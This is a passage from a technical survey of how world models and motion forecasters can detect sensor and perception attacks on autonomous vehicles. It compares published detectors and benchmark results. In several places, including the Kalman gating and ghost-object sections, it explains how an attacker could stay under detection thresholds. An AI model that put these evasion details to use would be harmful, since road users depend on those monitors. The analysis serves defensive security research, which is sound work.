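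The KL score did less well on weak observation noise, the change that most resembles a subtle sensor attack. Its AUROC on four robot tasks was 85%, 84%, 76% and 57%. An older detector, which predicts each feature of the observation with an ensemble of models, did better on all four, with scores from 85% to at least 99%, though its lead was slight on the task where it scored 85%. Perhaps compression removed part of the noise before it could affect the latent state used for the KL score. With strong noise, the KL score's AUROC was above 90% on all four tasks. The older detector's sensitivity also came with an average false alarm rate of 27.5% on unchanged robot tasks.

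A KL score normally needs a threshold, but the paper derives one from the model itself. It raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

KL(q ‖ p(z_t | h_t)) ≤ KL(q ‖ p(z_t | h_0)) − KL(q ‖ p(z_t | h_0, x_t)).

Here h_0 is an empty memory. The left side is the ordinary surprise. On the right, the first term measures how far off the model is with neither memory nor image, and the second measures how far off it is with the image alone. Suppose the two terms are 6 and 2 nats for a normal image. The limit is then 4, so a surprise of 0.5 passes. A strange image might raise the second term to 5 and the surprise to 7, which is above the new limit of 1. The false alarm rate, apparently per time step, was at most 1% in every unchanged environment tested.

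An image can be surprising merely because training never covered it. In a small grid world, an agent had learned to walk from left to right through a door and had almost no experience of the view from the other side. The KL score reacted to that view instead of the change the researchers had made, and its accuracy was 49%. Training the agent from both sides raised the accuracy to 91%. A driving model trained on few roundabouts could react to them in the same way.

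### Four ways to calculate the score

KL divergence is only one way to turn a learned model into an anomaly score. The main alternatives measure different things:

- Reconstruction error is the score that autoencoders use, and it involves no forecast.
- Latent prediction error is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one calculated from the new observation. It ignores the model's uncertainty, unlike the KL score.
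- Ensemble disagreement is the variance among the predictions of several models that trained on different random samples of the same data. A high value suggests unfamiliar conditions.
- Error divided by predicted uncertainty requires a model that outputs both a prediction and a standard deviation. An error of 2 metres counts as 4 if the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, and as 1 if it is 2 metres.

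Disagreement between models is limited as an attack detector because it does not use the new observation. If three models predict that the car ahead will be 19.9, 20.0 and 20.1 metres away, their disagreement is small whether the next observation puts the car at 20 metres or at 35. The score can rise only at the following step, when the false distance becomes an input.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023), by Haider and colleagues, combines an ensemble with a prediction error. Their detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), aims to find severe changes in how an environment responds to actions. It works in three stages:

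1. Each of M neural networks trains on its own random sample of normal transitions. A transition consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. The network learns to output a Gaussian distribution over the next state.
2. At each time step, every network draws K possible next states from its distribution, which gives M × K candidates.
3. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the observed next state and the closest candidate:

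s_t = min over m, k of ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}^{(m,k)}‖².

(On the right, s stands for a state, and ŝ for a candidate.)

Suppose the car ahead is 20 metres away, and the candidates for its distance half a second later are 19.0, 19.8, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.3 metres. The lowest represents hard braking. If the car does brake and ends up at 19.1 metres, the score is 0.1² = 0.01, whereas the squared distance from the average candidate would be 0.55. A false position of 25 metres scores 4.7² = 22.1. Taking the minimum therefore keeps the score low for rare events that are close to one of the candidates. But if an attacker makes the car appear to be at 19.1 metres, that also scores low, and drawing more candidates leaves fewer gaps where a false position would score high.

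Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged robot run, with changes to gravity or body mass. It outperformed the earlier detectors they compared it with. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) objects that this approach cannot identify unfamiliar states as the cause of a problem, because an agent may reach a state it has never been in while each step still follows the usual physics. A consistent false scene could escape a detector for the same reason.

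### The scores on common tests

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently. The researchers ran 20 episodes for each of nine kinds of fault, including noisy or missing sensor readings, delayed observations and a stuck engine control. They then ran a larger test in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), with fifteen detectors, six simulated environments and ten separately trained policies per environment. Its main results cover the four fault types that they could inject at graded strengths in every environment.

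| Score | AUROC on LunarLander, nine fault types | AUROC in six environments, four fault types |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 70.5% | 86.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 72.0% | 86.4% |
| Prediction error of a single model | not tested | 91.1% |
| PEDM | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| Calibrated and smoothed likelihood of the observed transition | not tested | about 96% |

These AUROCs compare individual time steps. The faults differ between the columns, so only comparisons within a column make sense.

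Scores that compare a forecast with what happened next did clearly better than reconstruction or disagreement. The ensemble added little, since PEDM scored only 0.6 percentage points higher than a single next-state model. Most of these models received a short list of positions and speeds, which is far easier to predict than a street scene. In Breakout, the only environment with images, PEDM scored 80.5%, disagreement 80.8% and the single model 82.1%, so the advantage of forecasting almost disappeared.

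In the larger study, Mittag and colleagues trained one model to predict the next state and another to infer the previous one, hoping that comparing the two would separate abnormal transitions from ones that are simply hard to predict. This combination reached 95.8%. With the same calibration and smoothing, the forward model alone did at least as well and raised alarms about two steps sooner. The researchers recommend this simpler version.

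Smoothing the combined score helped most. At medium fault strength, averaging the score over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC from 92.9% to 96.9%, but it also increased the average delay before an alarm from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The better detection is worth the delay for a lasting fault, but an attack that needs only three frames could be over before the average has risen far.

Delayed observations were among the hardest faults to detect. PEDM did best on them of the eight LunarLander detectors, with an AUROC of 69.7%. Catching 95% of the delayed time steps would have meant raising an alarm on 85% of the clean ones. An attacker who holds back a vehicle's sensor messages, as described in *STA*, creates much the same situation. Each delayed observation is genuine and differs only slightly from the current one.

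### Noise on real machines

Simulated states are exact unless a researcher adds noise, but a car has to estimate positions from sensor data. Errors in those estimates increase the prediction error even when there is no attack.

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a real robotic crane. Five operators moved a suspended load through random waypoints in 240 runs, of which 80 were normal, 40 included a collision, and 120 included a weakened or stopped motor. The researchers recorded every run both with accurate motion-capture equipment and with ordinary cameras plus neural networks.

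Their world model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each part of the crane's next state. The prediction error is

e_t = average over the last N steps of |s − ŝ| / σ̂,

where s is the observed state, ŝ the predicted one and σ̂ the predicted standard deviation. The detector then measures how far e_t lies from its usual distribution in ten normal runs. A second score uses an estimate of hidden properties such as motor strength, and either one can raise the alarm.

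The main results are reported as average precision, which summarises precision across detection rates. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random signal scored 0.17 in this test. A standard recurrent world model that used prediction error alone scored 0.86 with motion capture but 0.53 with cameras. The best version of AWARE scored 0.93 with motion capture and 0.77 with cameras. Its prediction error detected most of the collisions, while its estimate of hidden properties detected most of the mildly weakened motors and was less affected by noise. The prediction error performed much worse under camera noise, even when divided by the predicted standard deviation.

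A car's perception is closer to the camera condition than to motion capture, so these figures are a reason not to rely on prediction error alone. They are not evidence about attacks on perception, because the team excluded runs with blocked sensors or markers out of view. Beddow and colleagues also expect false alarms when a machine moves to new but normal operating conditions, such as different terrain, which a car does every time it leaves a motorway.

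In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) tested a simpler score on a real quadcopter. At each time step, DreamerV3 predicts the next 16 observations. The score, computed once those steps have passed, is the mean absolute difference between the predicted and actual values. Hitting the quadcopter with a broomstick produced a clear peak, though the score fluctuated more before and after the hit than it did in simulation. They plot individual runs and do not report detection or false alarm rates.

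The longer forecast could help detect attacks. A forecast made just before an attack starts contains no false data and covers the next 16 steps, so an error can persist longer than with a one-step predictor. However, the predictions become less accurate further ahead, and a sudden change has little weight in the average at first.

Domberg and Schildbach found that some changes to their simulated robots were visible in individual variables but not in the overall error. They relate their method to work by Garrido and colleagues (2025), who showed that a video model can learn how objects physically behave without labels. Garrido and colleagues use "violation of expectation", a framework from developmental psychology in which infants update their picture of the world when something unexpected happens. They look for errors in the model's predictions, and this prediction error corresponds to the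 infant's surprise.

### Clean errors change during an episode

A fair test has to separate the effect of a fault from changes in prediction error that would have happened anyway. In one of Domberg and Schildbach's examples, a simulated robot arm picks up a ball, carries it to a target and holds it there. The smoothed prediction error peaked at about 1.5 during the normal pickup and fell to about 0.4 while the arm held still. After the researchers altered the elbow joint, the error rose to about 1.0. The fault is obvious compared with the moments just before it, but a fixed threshold low enough to catch it would also have raised an alarm during the pickup.

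Mittag and colleagues found that prediction errors can change systematically even without a fault. Errors often rise later in an episode, especially near the end or when a robot touches something. If every fault starts a third of the way through, a detector can appear to work just because its score always rises after that point. In the six-environment study, they labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM, still separated the "faulty" part from the rest.

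Their solution is to run each episode twice with the same random seed, once with the fault and once without, and compare scores at the same time step. For one LunarLander detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, this reduced the AUROC from 90% to 54%, because nearly all of its apparent ability to detect faults had come from drift.

The detector itself can also correct for drift. The six-environment study does this by calculating

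z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t),

where i_t is the raw score and μ(t) and σ(t) are its mean and standard deviation at step t in clean runs. Compared with one correction for the whole episode, this raised the AUROC by 0.9 percentage points and brought the alarm forward by about 16 steps.

Step 300 of one road journey doesn't correspond to step 300 of another, so a car cannot use the step number to look up what is normal. It would have to use something else, such as its speed or the type of road. Tests of attack detectors must also account for the driving situation. If every simulated attack begins as the car approaches a junction, a detector that only responds to junctions will score well. A better test compares runs with and without the attack at the same place on the same route.

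### Applying world models to driving

*Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a conceptual overview from 2023, argues that a world model could replace several separate detectors because it can reconstruct, predict and supply compressed features in a single pass. It proposes using prediction to detect behaviour that becomes abnormal only over several frames, and reconstruction to detect unknown objects and unusual scenes. It does not cover sensor anomalies, though it says they may be detectable. The proposed approach also requires training data without anomalies, which is hard to guarantee in large collections of real driving.

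Ollick (2024) turned part of this plan into a detector in *Camera-based Anomaly Detection with Generative World Models*, a bachelor thesis from Karlsruhe. The detector uses MUVO, a world model that can predict future camera images from camera images, LiDAR data and the car's actions. It compares predicted and real images by absolute error, squared error and structural similarity. It also compares features from a network trained to recognise images, and adds a temporal difference that draws on earlier sensor data. Software then divides the image into individual objects and links the errors to them.

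This design decodes the prediction back into pixels before scoring it, so it doesn't use a latent score. Linking errors to objects should still help detect small adversarial patches, but the thesis is about detecting unusual driving situations, not attacks.

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, Gardille and Ahmad (2023) model how the simulated driving environment normally responds to actions, and raise an alarm when the prediction error departs from its usual noise. Their preliminary tests in CARLA concern subtle changes in dynamics, whereas an attack on the camera changes what the system observes, not the car's physics.

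Even a reliable alarm about unfamiliar conditions would not determine what the car should do. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) points out that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision, and its experiments show how difficult harmless and dangerous novelty are to separate.

Large video models such as Wayve's GAIA-1, which was trained on data from a fleet of cars, can generate realistic driving footage, but not all such models provide a KL score. The novelty detection paper could not calculate one for a diffusion model that generates images directly, so it compared pixels instead. On three changed versions of Freeway, the pixel comparison reached AUROCs of 98% to 99%, close to those of the KL score with DreamerV2. The KL score with a transformer-based world model reached only 68% to 88%. In this one simple game, the choice of world model mattered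 more than the choice between latent states and pixels.

Computation time is a further obstacle. A camera at 30 frames per second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame. PEDM typically took 0.22 milliseconds per time step in the six-environment study, and the detector that combined forward and backward models took 0.0017. But those networks had roughly 130,000 and 15,000 parameters and received at most 128 numbers at a time. Generating whole camera images requires far more computation, and a diffusion model repeats much of it several times for each image. Detection adds less computation if the car already runs the world model to plan its route through traffic.

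## How do motion forecasts expose false or altered objects?

Predicting a few positions takes far less computation than generating an image. A motion forecaster uses the tracks that the car's perception system already maintains, so it needs only a few numbers per object and doesn't have to predict trees, brickwork or lighting. But any mistakes in those tracks carry over into its forecasts. A forecast can expose a false object only if the object appears or moves in a way that is unexpected given earlier observations.

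### The check inside a Kalman filter

A tracker with a Kalman filter already calculates most of what a detector needs. Suppose the filter predicts that a car will be at position x̂, and the object detector then reports it at x. The prediction error is ν = x − x̂, with one component for each direction. The filter also estimates how large such errors usually are, in a covariance matrix S that combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the measurement noise. The anomaly score is

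s = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν.

In one dimension, this is the squared error divided by its variance. In two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres along each axis and no correlation between the axes, it becomes

s = (ν_x² + ν_y²) / 0.09.

If the errors are Gaussian and S is correct, a genuine observation scores above θ with probability e^(−θ/2). A false alarm rate of 1% per object per frame therefore requires θ = −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21. The largest error that passes is 0.3 × √9.21, or about 0.91 metres.

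That could let an attacker move a car's bounding box from the middle of its lane to the lane marking in a single frame without raising an alarm, because a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on either side.

The limit can differ by direction. Drivers brake and accelerate more abruptly than they move sideways, so the uncertainty is usually larger along the road than across it. With standard deviations of 0.5 metres along the road and 0.2 metres across it, the limits are 1.52 and 0.61 metres. Using separate limits makes a false lane change easier to detect but a false distance harder to detect.

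The limit also grows when the tracker loses sight of an object. If the object's speed is uncertain by 1 metre per second along each axis, half a second without observations adds (1 × 0.5)² = 0.25 to each variance. The diagonal entries of S then rise from 0.09 to 0.34, and the limit rises from 0.91 to 1.77 metres. An attacker who first hides a car for half a second can bring it back almost twice as far out of place. (Rules that add up scores over many frames can catch smaller shifts, provided the shifts persist.)

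### Objects without a track

Trackers also use this score, or a similar one, to decide which new box belongs to which track. They link a box to a track only if the score is below a limit, a step known as gating. If an attacker moves a car's box by 3 metres, the score in the example above is 100, so the tracker doesn't link the box to the car's track. It records a track with no observation and an observation with no track, rather than a 3-metre error. A monitor that checks only linked pairs would never receive a score above 9.21, so it would miss the most obvious attacks.

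A monitor therefore has to count failed matches as well as bad ones, but matches can also fail without an attack. A track can lose its observation because a lorry blocks the view or the object detector misses a frame. A box can appear without a track because a car has just overtaken or a pedestrian has stepped out from behind a van. A box without a track has no predicted position, so ν cannot be computed. Attackers create the same situation when they add a ghost object to a LiDAR scan.

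### Ghost objects in LiDAR scans

3D-TC2, an attack detector from 2021, predicts the whole road surface around the car, including the empty parts. Its forecasting network, MotionNet, divides a view from above into small cells and uses past LiDAR scans to predict what kind of object, if any, each cell will contain now. A separate object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds in the current scan. 3D-TC2 accepts a box as genuine if most of its cells match the prediction. It rejects a ghost car on an empty stretch of road because MotionNet predicted that those cells would be empty.

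The original test used 362 ghost objects in ten nuScenes scenes. Each ghost appeared in a single frame, and the preceding frames contained no false data. These conditions favour detection because the forecaster had no earlier false data that could lead it to predict the ghost.

3D-TC2 detected about 98% of ghost cars with either object detector, PointPillars or SECOND. It detected 57% of ghost pedestrians with PointPillars and 47% with SECOND. Some of these misses may be harmless, because when the object detector draws no box around a ghost pedestrian, 3D-TC2 has nothing to check, but the vehicle also has no false pedestrian to brake for.

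3D-TC2 flagged up to 95% of ghost cyclists, but it would probably flag most real cyclists too. Only 1% to 10% of the cells in cyclist boxes matched the prediction, and a box passes only if most of its cells match. The 3D-TC2 paper also gives different cyclist results in its text and its table, which is another reason not to rely on them.

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, and Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, supply one. They ran 3D-TC2 on the same attack data and found that it raised an alarm in about 20% of clean frames. Their own detector, ADoPT, compares individual LiDAR points instead of boxes:

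1. It estimates how each point moved between successive scans, using a small network that it fits to each pair of scans while the car is driving.
2. It moves the points from ten earlier scans to where they should be now, and merges them into one predicted scan.
3. It combines the predicted and observed points, groups nearby points into clusters, and removes every cluster that contains a predicted point.

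The remaining clusters contain only points that the forecast from earlier scans did not predict. A clean scan should have few or no such clusters.

Fake points can interfere with the first step. The fitting procedure moves the points of one scan towards those of the next, so a ghost car can pull real points towards itself. ADoPT counters this by penalising the network when neighbouring points in the same cluster move differently.

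The method depends on the clusters. When Cho and colleagues averaged the distances between predicted and observed points, they got 0.11 for clean scans and 0.13 for attacked ones, which is too close to tell them apart. Their cluster-based measure was 4.3 for clean scans and 35.3 for attacked ones. A small false object, like an adversarial patch in a camera image, barely changes an average over the whole scene.

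The table shows their results for dense ghosts (up to 200 points). It includes CARLO, an older detector that checks whether each object in a single scan is physically plausible given the paths of the laser beams.

| Detector | False alarm rate, per clean frame | Ghost cars detected | Ghost cyclists detected | Ghost pedestrians detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
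| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

CARLO did no better than guessing, since it raised alarms almost as often on clean frames as on attacked ones. ADoPT's main advantages over 3D-TC2 are that it detects small objects better and raises fewer false alarms. The gap was narrower on sparse ghost cars of at most 64 points, where ADoPT detected 85.4% at a false alarm rate of 9.3% per frame, while 3D-TC2 with SECOND detected 84.2% at 16.3%.

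There are two reasons to discount ADoPT's figures somewhat. First, Cho and colleagues tuned the clustering settings separately for dense and sparse ghosts to get the best balance of detections and false alarms, but on the road there is no way to know in advance which kind will appear. Second, the method took 2.1 seconds on their hardware, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres. A coarser version took 0.7 seconds but kept only about 87% of the detection accuracy.

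Most of ADoPT's misses were ghosts that touched a real object, because the ghost and the object form one cluster and some of that cluster's points were predicted. Cho and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway. That seems right for a ghost hidden against a lorry, but less so for one that makes a parked car appear to stick out into the lane.

### Checking the label against the motion

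A patch that makes a car look like a pedestrian may leave the car's detected position almost unchanged, so the Kalman score and a search for ghost objects may both miss the attack. PercepGuard can still catch it by checking whether an object's label matches its movement. This check relies on the same regularities of motion as a forecaster but does not make a forecast.

Its recurrent network receives one box at a time, as four numbers giving the coordinates of the box's centre, its height and its width. It learns from these boxes, for example, that a car in front tends to stay near the middle of the image, while a pedestrian on the pavement drifts towards the edge as the camera approaches. It then outputs the most likely class for the whole sequence, so comparing that class with the object detector's label requires no threshold.

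Attackers who know about PercepGuard have to change the box as well as the label. To make a car pass as a pedestrian, they optimise a patch that also makes the car's wide box taller, like a pedestrian's. Larger patches give them more control. On 416 × 416 pixel images from BDD100K, Man and colleagues detected 98.7% of such attacks with a 20 × 20 pixel patch, 90.3% at 40 × 40 and 85.7% at 60 × 60. The largest patch would entirely cover most cars seen from behind in that dataset.

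A tall box that stays in the middle of the image could be a pedestrian if the car behind it is moving slowly, but not if the car is doing 30 miles per hour. Man and colleagues therefore gave the network two more inputs, the ego vehicle's speed and the object's relative speed. In CARLA, this version detected 99.4% of attacks with the largest patch, as long as the attacker could tamper only with the camera.

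They present this as an improvement from 86% to 99%, but the 86% is for real footage from BDD100K and the 99% is for simulated footage from CARLA. The false alarm rate was also higher in CARLA, at 8% per object compared with 5%. Speed plausibly helps detection, but it is unclear how much of the 13-point gain comes from it, because they give no detection rate for the same attacks in CARLA without the speed inputs. Adding speed barely changed the false alarm rate, which stayed at about 8%.

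The researchers also tested PercepGuard against real attacks. They mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a truck and drove behind it with a dashboard camera, in a parking garage and on a campus street. In other runs, they projected images onto the vehicle in front. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses used pictures of people while the vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

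PercepGuard detected every optimised patch in these drives, including those designed to evade it. Physical noise made the detected boxes jump more than in simulation, and the patches meant to control the boxes made them even less stable. This is encouraging, but 45 attacks is a small sample, and the researchers tested only their smallest patch size because their screen was too small for the others.

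The network's standard for normal movement depends on its training data. When Man and colleagues trained PercepGuard in CARLA and tested it on BDD100K, the false alarm rate rose to 17% per object. They also advise against training it on American roads and using it in Britain without further training, because pedestrians in the American data appear more often on the right of the image. They recommend that an alarm warn the planner rather than tell it to ignore the object.

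### Successors to PercepGuard

Later systems use more evidence than the shape and movement of a box. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats a scene as a graph of objects and their relationships over time, then uses a statistical model called a conditional random field to find the set of labels that best fits the whole graph. A patch would therefore have to make the car's false label fit the objects around it as well as its own movement. Yu, Li and colleagues tested the system on recorded data and in real driving. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies checks across space and time to sensor spoofing more broadly, and is designed to detect and mitigate it in real time.

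*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) replaces PercepGuard's yes-or-no comparison with a score. One part of its network estimates the object's class from its appearance, and another estimates it from its movement. Each gives a probability distribution over the possible classes, P_vis and P_kin. The score is the KL divergence between the two, taken in both directions:

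E = KL(P_kin ‖ P_vis) + KL(P_vis ‖ P_kin).

Suppose the only classes are pedestrian and car. If an object's appearance gives a 0.9 probability of pedestrian and its movement gives a 0.9 probability of car, E is about 3.5. If appearance and movement give pedestrian probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, E is about 0.08. E is lower for a hesitant disagreement than for a confident one, whereas PercepGuard treats the two alike.

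The system also splits movement into slow trends and rapid jitter. A tracker normally smooths jitter away as noise, but it might be worth keeping. The tests with the monitor and projector suggest that an attacker who can give a box a plausible path may not be able to hold it steady.

When E exceeds its threshold, the system replaces the label based on the image with the one based on movement. On nuScenes, it corrected labels with 92.1% accuracy and added 19 milliseconds of computation, compared with 86.5% and 42 milliseconds for an earlier defence. Its accuracy was 72.4% against attackers who adapted to the defence. Automatic correction goes further than Man and colleagues recommend. It repairs labels during an attack, but a false alarm can cause it to mislabel a real pedestrian who moves unusually.

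*Spatiotemporal Consistency* (Muller, Wang and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes several of PercepGuard's designers, calls the approach a "universal defense" in its subtitle. The original PercepGuard paper was more modest, stating that consistency checks on a single type of sensor do not apply to attacks that remove an object, because an undetected object has no features to verify. A tracker can still register that an expected observation is missing, but only if it was already following the object.

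### False objects from other vehicles

In collaborative perception, cars exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. Most systems send compressed neural-network features instead of raw data. A car with valid credentials can send corrupted features, and the recipient cannot simply reject objects it doesn't detect itself, because finding such objects is the purpose of sharing.

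*GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack in which the attacker works out where the victim's own view is poor and concentrates false or altered detections there. The paper's defence uses movement to judge these uncertain objects. For each one, it finds the best-matching box in the previous frame, then the best match to that box in the frame before, and so on through the last five frames. This produces a short path described by the corners of the boxes.

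An autoencoder for sequences (an LSTM autoencoder), trained on normal traffic, then tries to rebuild the path. The result is a reconstruction error and not a prediction error, because the network receives the latest position along with the earlier ones. The temporal score for a neighbouring car is

L = (sum of reconstruction errors for matched objects) + κ × (number of unmatched objects),

where κ is a fixed penalty. The last term deals with objects that have no track. It cannot tell whether an unmatched object is a ghost or a car that has just come into view, but a neighbour that keeps supplying objects without a past builds up a high score. In one example scene, the average error for normal cars was about 0.01, while the attackers' highest errors exceeded 0.4 and more of their objects had no match.

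A spatial check compares the recipient's own detections with the combined ones, giving less weight to places where the recipient's view is poor. GCP adds the spatial and temporal scores and compares the total with scores from normal cars. If two of 99 normal scores are at least as high, the p-value is (1 + 2)/(1 + 99) = 0.03. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for multiple tests, then selects which cars to exclude so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of the excluded cars are normal. Tao and colleagues set that share at 36%, which caught every attack in a small sample of 389 observations.

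They measure the benefit mainly by how well the recipient detects objects. The table gives average precision at two thresholds, counting a detected box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50% or by at least 70%. Two cars were malicious, and a quarter of all messages were corrupted.

| Data and defence | Average precision, 50% overlap | Average precision, 70% overlap |
|---|---|---|
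| Shared data, no attack | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| Shared data under attack, full GCP | 76.6% | 75.6% |
| Shared data under attack, spatial check only | 69.2% | 62.4% |
| Shared data under attack, temporal check only | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Shared data under attack, no defence | 54.8% | 45.1% |
| Own sensors only | 64.1% | 62.0% |

The temporal check alone was barely better than ignoring the other cars at 50% overlap, and worse at 70%. Adding it to the spatial check improved the result by about 7 points at 50% overlap and 13 at 70%, apparently because the two checks err in different cases.

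With no attackers present, GCP reduced average precision at 50% overlap from 80.5% to 78.4%, presumably because it sometimes excludes a benign car. The loss is small, but it applies to every ordinary drive.

The attackers also made detection easier by sending corrupted messages only some of the time, so the path of a false object often had gaps or sudden changes. GCP discards messages that it classifies as malicious and fills the resulting gaps with a Kalman filter, which keeps some of the false data out of its history. Tao and colleagues did not test attackers who plan a smooth false path over many frames. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes attackers who do, choosing a false position for each frame so that the victim's forecaster predicts a lane change.

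### Small changes that mislead a forecaster

An attacker can also target the forecaster by altering a car's past positions so slightly that the path looks normal but the forecast based on it is badly wrong. Each change is too small for a comparison with a one-step prediction to reveal much. The longer forecast would differ greatly from what the car later did, but the planner would have acted on the forecast before that error could be measured.

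Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, therefore look for signs of tampering in the past positions. They took the last two seconds of each car's path (20 positions) from Argoverse 1 and 2, public datasets of recorded traffic with road maps, and altered the positions using an optimisation procedure. Attacks meant to push the forecast sideways counted as successful if they added more than 1.5 metres of sideways error. Others could cause errors in any direction and had to make the forecast wrong by more than 5 metres on average. The test included only successful attacks.

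Two detectors each start with a network that processes the path together with the road map and the surrounding traffic. Only one of them is trained on labelled attacks. It learns to place normal scenes close together in an abstract space and attacked scenes further away, and a simple classifier then separates them.

The unlabelled version compresses each scene into ten numbers and tries to rebuild the path from them. Three numbers represent whether the car is going straight, left or right, and one represents how closely it follows the vehicle in front. The other six have no set meaning. A path that doesn't fit these ordinary driving habits should produce a large reconstruction error.

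| Detector | AUROC, sideways attacks | AUROC, attacks in any direction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled attacks | 98% on both datasets | 93% to 94% |
| Trained without attacks | 79% to 83% | 77% to 81% |
| Classifier using accelerations only, trained on labelled attacks | 64% to 75% | 59% to 63% |

The accelerations alone were a poor guide even with labels, so the road and the other traffic seem to matter a great deal. For example, a slight swerve that is normal before a bend would be strange on a straight road.

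The labelled detector also works less well on attacks that differ from its training examples. When it was trained only on sideways attacks, its AUROC for attacks in any direction on Argoverse 1 fell from 93% to 89%. That is still better than the unlabelled detector, but both kinds of attack came from the same optimisation method, so attacks from a new method could lower the AUROC further.

The unlabelled detector better represents a car facing an unknown attack, but its results are weak for practical use. The published scores for attacks in any direction imply that, at a detection rate of 80%, precision was about 55% on Argoverse 1 and 40% on Argoverse 2. Attacks seem to have made up roughly a quarter of the test data, judging by detectors that performed close to chance. Precision would be far lower on a real road, where nearly all paths are genuine.

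### Forecasts with several possible futures

GCP and the 2026 system that compares appearance with movement are recent, but neither uses a modern motion forecaster to predict where objects will be. 3D-TC2 compares a learned forecast with later detections, but it dates from 2021. Published attack detectors built on current forecasters appear to be rare or nonexistent, so nobody has shown how much attack detection would improve with better forecasts.

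Many current forecasters predict several possible paths, each with a probability, whereas a Kalman filter gives a single prediction. A natural anomaly score for such a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability density it assigns to the observed position.

Suppose a forecaster gives a car a 90% chance of staying in the middle of its lane over the next second, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. It gives a 10% chance that the car will start to change lanes and end up 1.5 metres to the side, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. An observed shift of 1.5 metres is five standard deviations from the first path, so a Kalman filter that assumed the car would stay in lane would raise an alarm. A detector can instead use both paths and score the shift by the negative natural log of its probability density, so that less expected shifts score higher. The 1.5-metre shift then scores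 2.3. A shift of 0.8 metres, which falls between the two paths, scores 2.9, and a shift of 3 metres scores 9.3.

This should reduce false alarms from real lane changes. However, a fake lane change can also score lower than a smaller shift that fits neither path, so an attacker with access to a similar forecaster could choose a false position from the likely futures it predicts.

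## How large are prediction errors in ordinary traffic?

People brake, turn and change lanes for reasons that can't be inferred from their past positions, so even a good forecaster is often wrong about ordinary driving. An attack stands out only if it causes larger prediction errors than ordinary driving does. Researchers publish forecasting errors on public datasets, but mainly for work on helping cars plan their paths. Some of their standard measures make a forecaster look much more accurate than it would be when used to detect attacks.

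### How researchers score a forecast

Suppose a forecaster predicts where a car will be at T future moments, ŷ_1 to ŷ_T, and the car's actual positions turn out to be y_1 to y_T. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026) gives the formulas for the two most common measures. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment:

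ADE = (1/T) · Σ_t ‖ŷ_t − y_t‖

FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

If a forecast is off by 0.5, 1 and 3 metres at three successive moments, the average displacement error (ADE) is 1.5 metres and the final displacement error (FDE) is 3 metres.

When a forecaster outputs several possible paths, researchers usually report the smallest error among k of them, where k is often 5 or 6. The miss rate is the share of cases in which all k paths end too far from the actual position, which on Argoverse 2 means more than 2 metres away, according to *LANet* (2025).

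Best-of-k scoring suits planning, where the real future must be among the options the vehicle prepares for. But it overstates how well a forecaster works as a detector, because it counts only the path that turned out to be most accurate and ignores how unlikely the forecaster had rated it.

Suppose the forecaster gives a car a 70% chance of going straight on at a junction and a 5% chance of turning right, and the car turns right. The most likely path might end 20 metres from the car, and the right-turn path 1 metre from it. The best-of-six error, which is measured from the closest path, is then 1 metre, but a detector that uses the most likely path gets an error of 20 metres and raises a false alarm. Using the closest path, as PEDM does, would avoid that alarm but would also miss a false car near any of the six paths. A detector therefore has to account for the probability that the forecaster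 gave to the path the car took.

Some leaderboards partly correct for this by adding (1 − p)² to the best-of-six error, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the best path. Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026), in *MoCAR*, report an error of 1.17 on Argoverse 2 without this penalty and 1.83 with it, so the average penalty is 0.66. If p were the same in every case, it would be about 19%, barely above the 17% that each path would get if all six were equally likely. So the forecaster often gives the best path a fairly low probability.

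### Errors of current forecasters

The table shows recent results for final displacement error.

| Dataset and forecaster | Horizon | Error with one forecast | Error with the best of k | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
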